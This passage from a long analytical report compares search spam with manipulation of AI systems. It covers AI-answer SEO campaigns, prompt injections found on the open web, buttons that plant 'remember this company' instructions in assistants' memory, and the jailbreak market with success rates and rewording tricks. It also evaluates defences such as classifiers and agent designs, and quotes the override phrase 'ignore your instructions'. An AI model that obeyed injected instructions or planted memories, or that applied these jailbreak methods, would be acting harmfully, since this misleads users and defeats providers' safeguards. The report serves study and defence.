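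The bicycle campaign still consisted mostly of rankings for months after the broadcast. They made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August. That changed in the first days of September, and 71 of the next 80 placements took other forms. Many were presented as corrections, which warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the client's "real" standing. Most of the accounts that posted the new articles had posted rankings for the same client in August. China's internet regulator condemned malicious GEO marketing in a bulletin on September 2, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the bulletin caused the switch. Clients may have wanted something new.

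The Beijing newspaper 北京青年报 found in June that the trade had survived and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Vendors who used to offer to influence a model's answers now talked about "source management" and about making models describe a brand accurately.

Fake-luxury sellers typically needed one or two weeks to replace a shop after a brand owner seized its address. The bicycle campaign needed only days to replace a format that had attracted attention, and it didn't need new accounts. Titles are even easier to change than web addresses, so a filter that recognises this year's titles will probably stop working soon. Tang and colleagues suggest looking at how the accounts behave together instead. Many pairs of accounts on different platforms publish the same titles, typically about half an hour apart, and vendors can't hide this pattern without making copying slower and more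 expensive.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

Google's security researchers studied indirect prompt injection by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages.

They first searched for typical phrases, such as "ignore your instructions". Most of the results were harmless, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections in order to explain them. They therefore used a Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked what was left. Keyword stuffing was easier to recognise than prompt injection, because few honest pages repeat a phrase like "cheap pills" forty times.

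Besides pranks, the researchers found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others who told AI systems to stay away. One owner who wanted to keep them out tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Other injections promoted the owner's business, including an elaborate one apparently written by a commercial SEO tool. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were simple and unlikely to work. The researchers saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers had already published.

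Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The researchers use "malicious" for theft and destruction, so the figure probably leaves out the promotional injections that most resemble search spam. The archive also excludes most social media, and the search looked for known phrases, so it would miss injections that use new ones. Early researchers of web spam had rough estimates of its share of all pages, but no comparable figure exists for injections.

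### A button that changes an assistant's memory

*Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reports a more businesslike use of injections. Many assistants can save facts about a user for later conversations, and many accept links that open a new conversation with a message already filled in. Some websites use both features in a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. The button's message asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

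The method gets around the rule that text on a web page has no authority, because the button's text arrives as a message from the user, who clicked to get the summary.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive messages tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising. The researchers traced the trend to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, promoted as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". CiteMET's creator replied that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*).

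Microsoft compares the technique to search poisoning and to adware, unwanted software that shows ads on a person's computer. Adware seems the closer comparison, because a saved memory could affect a user's answers until somebody deletes it, whereas Google ranks pages again for every search. The companies involved are more like J.C. Penney than the pill shops, but a search penalty wouldn't remove what a customer's assistant has already saved.

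The 50 messages show that companies are trying this at almost no cost, but not how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the instruction. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours others had reported.

### What nobody has counted

Researchers know far more about the customers of search spam than about the people who act on manipulated AI answers.

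| | Search spam | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in results for targeted queries | Redirects made up nearly 60% of results for drug queries in late 2012 | 4.5 to 20% of cited pages |
| Visitors who buy | Between about 0.3 and 3.2% for pharmacies | Unknown |
| Orders | About ten a day at one fake Chanel shop | Unknown |
| Sellers' profit | 16.3% of revenue for affiliate programmes | Unknown |
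| Lifetime of a success | Median of 15 to 47 days for a hacked site | Unknown for a mention or a saved memory |
| Effect of removal on sales | Orders slowed after the KEY campaign lost its results | Unknown |

The old methods of counting sales don't transfer well to AI answers. Wang and colleagues could estimate a shop's sales from its order numbers because almost all of its customers came through spam. A bicycle company also sells through dealers, advertisements and word of mouth, so its order numbers wouldn't show which buyers had asked an assistant. Buyers may not leave a trail of clicks either. 古 cites research by the Pew Research Center in which users clicked on an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15 percent when it didn't. A shopper can also read a recommendation and buy the product in a shop the next day.

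Outsiders also can't tell how often anyone asks the questions that vendors target. First place in an answer is worth very little if only three people ask the question each month. Some assistants can't be tested from abroad. Tang and colleagues, working from the United States, couldn't test ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most widely used assistants, because it blocks access from outside the mainland.

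## How are jailbreaks shared and sold?

A jailbreak only gets its user an answer or service that the provider withholds. It doesn't bring in customers, as a paid placement in an AI answer can. Anyone who wants to make money from jailbreaks therefore has to find users who will pay for them, even though plenty of people give them away.

### Prompts that people gave away

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. Their 14 sources included Reddit forums, prompt-collection websites and groups on Discord, a chat platform where many groups admit members only by invitation. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks.

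The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 79 percent of these accounts shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. Shen and colleagues counted accounts, so one person with several accounts would look like several occasional posters.

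The researchers also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups typically involved two accounts and died out after 42 days. The larger groups involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days, probably because people copied and varied whatever worked. SEO contests had spread new link tricks in much the same way.

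Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75 percent appeared on collection websites such as FlowGPT, where a user could publish a jailbreak together with a model to run it on. Visitors could then start typing without copying a prompt into ChatGPT, which made the jailbreak more like a free service than a shared text.

Some Discord users asked other members not to post their jailbreaks on public platforms, for fear of detection. One group of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Secrecy makes sense for jailbreaks because a provider can retrain its detectors on any that become public. Jailbreaks also work just as well in private, unlike spam pages, which have to be public to earn anything.

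### What one update did

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 main groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, asking each question five times. They counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question, even if the answer was wrong. They used three dated versions of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to see how OpenAI's defences had changed.

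| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The first column is high because the model seldom refused questions about lobbying, law or finance, even though the policy covered them. In the November version, 71 percent of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. Asking plainly now worked much better than using an average jailbreak. The new version refused to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves, regardless of the question.

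The update had disabled most of the jailbreak texts in circulation, but a safeguard like that is weak against the same ideas in new wording. When the researchers had software reword the jailbreaks, average success rose from 10 percent to between 27 and 39 percent, depending on the method, and the best result rose from 48 to 86 percent. Rewording usually took fewer than ten attempts. Three jailbreaks from smaller groups also still worked more than 80 percent of the time without rewording.

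Even so, a good jailbreak in 2023 lasted for months. The March and June results are almost identical, and one of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. Lifetimes now seem to be much shorter. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes growing frustration on cybercrime forums from late 2024. Users wrote that jailbreaks for the main chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for a week or a few days. These are complaints, not measurements, but a fall from months to days is too large for exaggeration alone to explain.

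A short lifetime makes each jailbreak worth less. It also gives people a reason to pay somebody who will keep finding new ones.

### Twenty-five listings out of 13,353

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for such sellers by searching nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, of which only 25 offered a model for crimes such as writing phishing emails or malicious software. Eleven sellers posted these 25 listings, which advertised 14 services in total. The first listing appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

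| Service | Price in 2023 | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Stopped in January 2024, when OpenAI retired an old model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Stopped for the same reason |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | Website closed by March 2024 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Still running in March 2024 |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Seller took payment and delivered nothing |
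| BadGPT | $120 a month | Website closed by March 2024 |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Seller took payment and delivered nothing |

Some of these services offered very little of their own. BadGPT and XXXGPT both ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and XXXGPT added a jailbreak.

The researchers got nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples. Three other sellers promised access as soon as payment arrived, then sent nothing. Another became suspicious when the researchers asked how well the product worked, and refused to sell. Cheating is easy because a customer who has paid in cryptocurrency for an illegal service has nobody to complain to.

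WormGPT was the best known of these services. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses it used and counted 84 payments, worth $28,325, between July 20 and September 12, 2023. That comes to about $520 a day, less than a quarter of the estimate for a single fake Chanel shop. WormGPT's income is weak evidence of its quality, since at least some of its customers got nothing.

Sellers also competed with free chatbots. Lin and colleagues found 198 with similar purposes on FlowGPT and Poe, two platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot built on someone else's model. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers reported all 198 to the platforms, but months later 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

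Only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked in March 2024. Three of the others had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, presumably for reasons unrelated to crime. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online, even though most of the products had stopped working or had never existed. Counting advertisements would therefore have overstated the number of working products.

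### Rented models under new names

Jailbreak sellers still depend on other people's models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market was consolidating around services that jailbreak commercial models for their customers. Rapid7, another security company, found that sellers in early 2026 offered subscriptions, private support channels and promises of privacy, but little new technology. Subscriptions suit this market because jailbreaks keep breaking, and a subscription makes the seller responsible for finding the next one.

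The sellers of a service called Xanthorox advertised it as a custom model that ran on their own computers. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google closed the accounts involved. Pharmacy spammers could lose their search results in the same way, but Google didn't supply the pills they sold.

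Kriminal, a criminal AI tool that became popular in 2026, is sold openly. ThreatDown, a security company that examined its code, found it on the ordinary web, indexed by Google, with prices from $12.99 a month. It has five price levels and takes cryptocurrency through a checkout page that resembles a well-known legitimate one, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that the service runs on Grok, a commercial model that the sellers rent, although they claim to have their own unrestricted AI. Some of the evidence is Kriminal's own answers about itself, which aren't very reliable, but the code pointed to the same model.

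Some services don't contain a jailbreak. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (December 2026) describes a study in which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The service used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity, and several of the advertised hacking features didn't exist.

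The study found prices from 60 to 700 dollars for such services. If each of the 200 customers paid once within that range, the service took in between 12,000 and 140,000 dollars. That could be a decent income for one person, but it's small for a trade that has been in the news since 2023. The other 95 percent of registered users never paid, so far more people seem to be curious about criminal AI than willing to buy it.

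### Stolen accounts with a guarantee

A service that runs on a commercial model needs accounts, and providers close the ones they catch. This has helped create a second market, which sells access to the models themselves. Much of what it sells is stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts of LLM access that left victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that some victims, including banks, retailers and transport companies, ran up more than $100,000 in a single day. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, adds that a few lost a million dollars before anyone cut off the access. David also describes Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. Google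 believes the service runs on stolen keys.

Google's researchers have seen sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) reports this from a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to 200 dollars a month, and a 97 percent discount would cut that to six dollars. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account.

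That guarantee matters more than the discount. In a hypothetical example, a seller charges 100 customers 13 dollars a month each for jailbroken access and needs ten working accounts at any time to serve them. Each account costs six dollars and lasts three days before the provider closes it, so the seller needs 100 accounts a month. Those cost 600 dollars, leaving 700 of the 1,300 dollars in revenue. If the provider closed accounts after one day, the seller would need 300 a month and would lose 500 dollars.

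If the accounts come with a guarantee, the seller pays 60 dollars for the first ten and nothing more, however fast the provider closes them. The thief who supplies the accounts has to replace the closed ones, and can do so as long as stolen keys are plentiful. Closing accounts is then about as effective as seizing the web address of a fake-handbag shop. Companies would hurt this trade more by protecting their keys better, because replacements would become scarce.

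It's hard to know how often sellers keep their promises. Sophos saw two unknown sellers quickly attract interest and endorsements when they offered access to several models on underground forums. But Hughes and colleagues saw a clear increase in fraud in 2026, usually by people who pretended to resell access to Claude. An offer of a 97 percent discount may therefore be for an account that doesn't exist.

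Some groups can create their own accounts rather than buy them. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hacking groups linked to China that used software to register many accounts automatically and spread their requests across them. Closing one account barely interrupts such a group, and free trials can cover part of the cost.

None of this access is a jailbreak, because a model refuses the same requests on a stolen account as on a legitimate one. A buyer who wants forbidden answers still needs a way around the refusals. Many buyers may not want forbidden answers, though. Hughes and colleagues found forum users who were hitting the usage limits on their accounts and wanted premium access for less money.

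The resale of American models in China is mostly a separate business. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other models. The companies that make these models don't allow their use in China. The resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. They break a rule about who may use the models, but their customers can get the same answers as any American subscriber.

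Counting these sales as part of the jailbreak market would therefore greatly overstate its size. But the two trades affect each other. Google warns that services that pool many users' requests can hide individual users from a provider's safety monitoring, so a criminal may be hard to distinguish from programmers who only want help with their code.

### What cybercriminals tell each other

Most reports on criminal AI come from companies that sell security or models. These companies have good access to evidence, but they choose which cases to publish, and alarming cases are good for business. Hughes and colleagues instead used CrimeBB, an archive at Cambridge of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude", and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed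 about 3,200 of these closely, and one read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the search to July 2026 and analysed another 575 discussions.

They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners rarely reported that a chatbot had helped them commit a crime they couldn't have committed before. They could already get ready-made attack tools, often for free, and many came to the forums as much for company as for instruction. Experienced programmers did find chatbots useful, but mostly for ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak. In 2026 forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did, and many then complained they couldn't make money from what they built.

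Interest in AI models built for crime has declined since early 2024. WormGPT never came up in more than about 25 discussions at a time. Most people who wrote about such services wanted free access or speculated about the future, and hardly anyone described a success. When one service shut down, its apparent developers conceded that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

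Why did the trade stay so small? Hughes and colleagues draw on a model of criminal innovation by Anderson and colleagues, which has six stages. A new criminal technique first needs the right preconditions, and somebody has to overcome the barriers to entry. Criminals then look for ways to grow and run into bottlenecks. Growth also depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. Finally, competition and a shortage of victims or other resources set a limit. Here is how the six stages might apply to pharmacy spam and to jailbreak services:

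| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Jailbreak services |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Demand for pills that sellers couldn't easily advertise | Useful models that refuse some requests |
| Barriers to entry | Sellers needed hacked sites with a good reputation | Low in 2023, when free jailbreaks lasted for months, and higher since late 2024 |
| Ways to grow | Affiliate programmes supplied shops, payments and pills | Subscriptions to a rented model |
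| Bottlenecks | Few banks would take the shops as clients | Jailbreaks stop working within days, and providers close accounts |
| Weak defenders | Hacked sites often redirected visitors for weeks | Providers can watch requests and update their models, though shared accounts hide some users |
| Saturation | The first page of results has few places | Free alternatives and many similar sellers |

Pharmacy spam got through all six stages and made a lot of money, but jailbreak services seem to be stuck at the bottleneck. Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards can cause this without being unbreakable. If jailbreaks stop working every week, an individual can still look for new ones, but it's hard to build a large automated business on them. The forum users they studied responded by trying more elaborate jailbreaks or by moving to open-weight models, which the users found slower and less capable.

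Hughes and colleagues also see what people pay for as evidence that safeguards work. In 2023 one forum member charged a dollar each for fake nude images of real women, which suggests that customers couldn't easily make them with ordinary tools. In early 2026, by contrast, users of Grok's image generator could produce sexualised images of real people with almost no effort. The researchers suggest tracking the price of such services to measure how well safeguards work. This is a good idea, but a price can also fall because more sellers enter the market. If safeguards improve at the same time, the price might stay the same despite both changes.

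AI did make a difference in areas where criminals had already automated most of the work, such as search spam, social media bots and some romance scams. Search spammers complained that they were earning less because people asked chatbots instead of searching, so they used language models to produce more pages. Some were experimenting with generative engine optimization (GEO). One claimed to own more than 30 percent of the sources that ChatGPT used for questions about one niche, though this hadn't yet brought any visitors. These people already knew how to run fake accounts and get pages noticed, which made it easy to move from search results to AI answers but is of little use for selling jailbreaks.

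### How much could the forums miss?

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, where organised groups and state hackers have little reason to discuss their methods. Some of the trade may have moved to private channels, and people who find a profitable method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods have usually led to a visible trade in tools and guides, and they found no such trade. This argument is reasonable for beginners and small-time criminals, who need to buy tools, but weaker for groups that can build their own.

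Google Threat Intelligence Group, by contrast, concluded that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made crime easier for people with little skill or money. Google based this on what sellers were offering, whereas Hughes and colleagues also read what customers wrote afterwards. Both can be right about what they saw, but the listings that stayed up after their services closed in 2024, and the invented features in the leaked service, are good reasons to give more weight to the customers' accounts.

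Google has the better evidence about the most capable criminals. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and it was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account of anything like this on the forums. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, and it didn't report that they had bought a jailbreak.

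## Which technical defences last when attackers adapt?

Jailbreaks that worked for months in 2023 now seem to last only days, so some of the providers' defences must be working. It's hard to tell which, because researchers often test a defence only against attacks that already exist. Attackers who adapt have defeated many published defences, as *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out.

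Search engines had similar trouble. They filtered text, updated their filters, gave more weight to trusted sources and stopped reading what spammers wrote in the keywords meta tag. Each of these defences has a counterpart for language models.

### A million false alarms a day

Even an accurate filter struggles when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a provider receives a billion prompts a day, and one in 100,000 is an attack, which makes 10,000 attacks. The filter detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts:

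attacks caught = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

harmless prompts flagged = 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 106 is correct. Catching every attack would hardly help, since it would add just 500 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

This problem was much easier for search engines because spam was common. Suppose the same filter checked a billion pages and a tenth of them were spam, the low end of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's estimate. It would catch 95 million spam pages and wrongly flag 900,000 others, so 99 percent of its flags would be right.

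A provider can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them. If the second check cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and still caught 95 percent of the flagged attacks, about 10,000 harmless prompts and 9,025 attacks would remain flagged.

### Screening both sides of a conversation

Anthropic uses this kind of two-step check in its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may discuss.

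The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

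Separate classifiers have a weakness, because an answer can seem harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore describe an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. On its own it cost half as much again as the old pair, so they put a cheaper test in front of it. This test, called a probe, uses numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes:

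score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in the answer, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's results over nearby words so a single alarming word doesn't trigger it. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also checks it, and the system weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent in the final decision.

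For a month starting December 1, 2025, the researchers ran this system in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The researchers also paid testers to look for high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

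| System | Computing cost, compared with the old design | High-risk flaws found | Testers' attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

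The saving in computing is impressive. Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1 percent to the computing needed. The improvement in wrong refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the original 0.38 percent, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of prompts. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. In the invented example of a billion prompts a day, a 0.05 percent refusal rate would mean 500,000 refusals a day, at least 490,000 of them wrong.

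The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. They found one high-risk flaw, compared with the roughly four they would have found at the old design's rate in the same number of attempts. At that rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been about one in nine, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

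A filter also protects only the conversations it runs on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case where the filters were off without an attacker having to disable them.

### What to do with a flag

Providers can use a less precise filter if it only decides which conversations people should review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude, after responding, assigns each of its own conversations a harm category and a priority score. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier,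 which can also be wrong. In the invented example, a 1 percent rate would produce ten million false alarms a day. That is too many conversations to refuse or to have people read, so the priority score is essential for choosing which ones to review.

Being flagged can also cost an attacker money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model responds, including biology requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, presumably because honest users pay too when their requests are wrongly blocked. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw, so even a charge of one cent per attempt would have come to almost $2,000. But an attacker using a stolen account avoids the charge, because the account's owner pays it.

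Filters work best when they don't have to judge meaning. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets in a model's instructions from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But developers can write this kind of check only for something specific, such as a password. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon, or every undeserved product recommendation.

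### Retraining every week

Affiliate spam in Google's results fell after updates and slowly recovered between them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak filter decays in the same way. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after the researchers removed prompts that were mislabelled or worked for only one purpose.

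The other 3,000 simulate daily use. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day at random. Half the time they favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, as a beginner might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They then paired each jailbreak with a harmful question.

A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. The researchers also retrained a copy every week, adding new prompts that the copy itself had labelled as harmless or as jailbreaks, without checking the labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this cut the average share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

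With 10,000 attacks a day, as in the invented example, the unchanged detector would miss about 400 and the retrained one 30. Both would still raise the million false alarms, because they wrongly flag the same share of harmless prompts.

Training a detector on its own labels works only if it already recognises most new attacks. When the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, it missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks even at a looser false positive rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent when it had correct labels every week. In two families of computer-generated attacks that weren't in its data, it caught only 10 and 14 percent of those that produced harmful answers.

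Piet and colleagues built a second tool for such cases that ignores the wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the tool replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt gets harmful answers to those too. It caught 51 percent of the successful attacks in one new family and 79 percent in the other. But it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

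The weekly results probably overstate how well the detector would work today. Most of the simulated attacks reused the same 76 jailbreaks, so the detector was often tested on wording it had already learned. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. An attacker who tests new wording against a filter can adapt much faster than the people who copied popular jailbreaks in 2023. Even then, software could reword many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's November 2023 update had disabled and make them work again.

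Developers can also retrain the main model, but this is expensive, and Piet and colleagues point out that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that a model trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same situation. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider variety. This resembles Google's effort to judge the quality of whole sites instead of blocking one spam technique at a time.

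### Does it matter who wrote the page?

Filters for unusual text missed the 13-word advertisements that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov planted in search results, because the wording was ordinary. A search engine can avoid this problem by evaluating the source. TrustRank did this with links, and Tang and colleagues propose doing it with groups of accounts. Building a good reputation takes a spammer far more time or money than rewriting a page.

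GEO Defender, the newest defence against malicious GEO, is a partial step in this direction. It gives some pages less weight instead of blocking them, but still judges them by their text. Li, Shao and colleagues introduced it in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* in September 2026. They gave AI models questions with ten web pages each, after rewriting one of the pages using one of seven GEO methods. The rewritten page kept its original facts, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong.

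GEO Defender has two parts. The first is a small ranking model, trained to rank the original page and other honest pages above the rewritten one. It passes the top five pages to the model that writes the answer. The second is a set of written rules about which sources to trust, which the answering model also receives. Another model wrote these rules by comparing successful and failed defences. The researchers built both parts from only 36 examples covering three of the GEO methods, and tested them on 616 others covering all seven.

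They also measured how much the answers relied on honest pages. A score of 100 percent means the answers relied on them as much as they did when none of the ten pages had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page, GPT-5.5 | Use of honest pages, GPT-5.5 | Answers using the rewritten page, average of five models | Use of honest pages, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
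| None | 45% | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| A plain warning about manipulated sources | 36% | 72% | 47% | 83% |
| Ranking model alone | 10% | 99% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Written rules alone | 10% | 78% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Both parts | 5% | 87% | 6% | 94% |

A filter for unusual text left the average almost unchanged at 50 percent, consistent with the forum experiments. The plain warning made GPT-5.5 less likely to use sources in general, and honest pages lost more than the rewritten page did. GEO Defender did much better on average, but two of the five models account for most of the gain in the use of honest sources, and GPT-5.5 used honest sources slightly less than it did without a defence. For GPT-5.5, the ranking model alone looks like the better choice if the aim is to protect honest publishers, because it stopped most of the manipulation and increased the use of honest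 pages.

But the test can't show how the defence would affect honest publishers who follow GEO advice. Li and colleagues count every rewritten page as an attack, although honest publishers can use the same methods. A search engine that used this defence might therefore demote honest publishers' pages along with dishonest ones, and the benchmark would count each demotion as a success. The main tests also don't include anyone who rewrites pages to get past GEO Defender itself.

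### Text that can't give orders

Search engines could ignore the keywords tag, but an AI agent can't ignore web pages and emails if its job is to read them. The agent's designers can still stop that text from triggering actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to cause a harmful action.

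They describe six designs that follow it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss, and somebody has hidden an instruction in a calendar entry. In one design, the assistant must commit to its plan before it opens the calendar, so the hidden text can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still alter the email's contents. In a related design, the assistant writes its plan as a computer program.

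A stricter design uses two models. The first can send emails but has no access to the calendar, while the second reads the calendar but has no tools. The second model stores its result under a label, and the first can have ordinary software send the labelled text without reading that text itself. For a large set of documents, a separate model can read each one and return only a yes or no, so a malicious file can't affect how the system judges the others.

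The simplest design lets a model choose actions from a fixed list but never shows it the results. Another protects against malicious users by deleting their message before the model replies. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database search, then delete the message before writing a reply, so the customer can't use it to talk the chatbot into a discount.

All these designs give up some usefulness, because an agent that can't act on what it reads can't do every task. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss for two existing designs and a new one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which the model that reads can send the model that acts only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list.

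| What may pass from the untrusted text | Task | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
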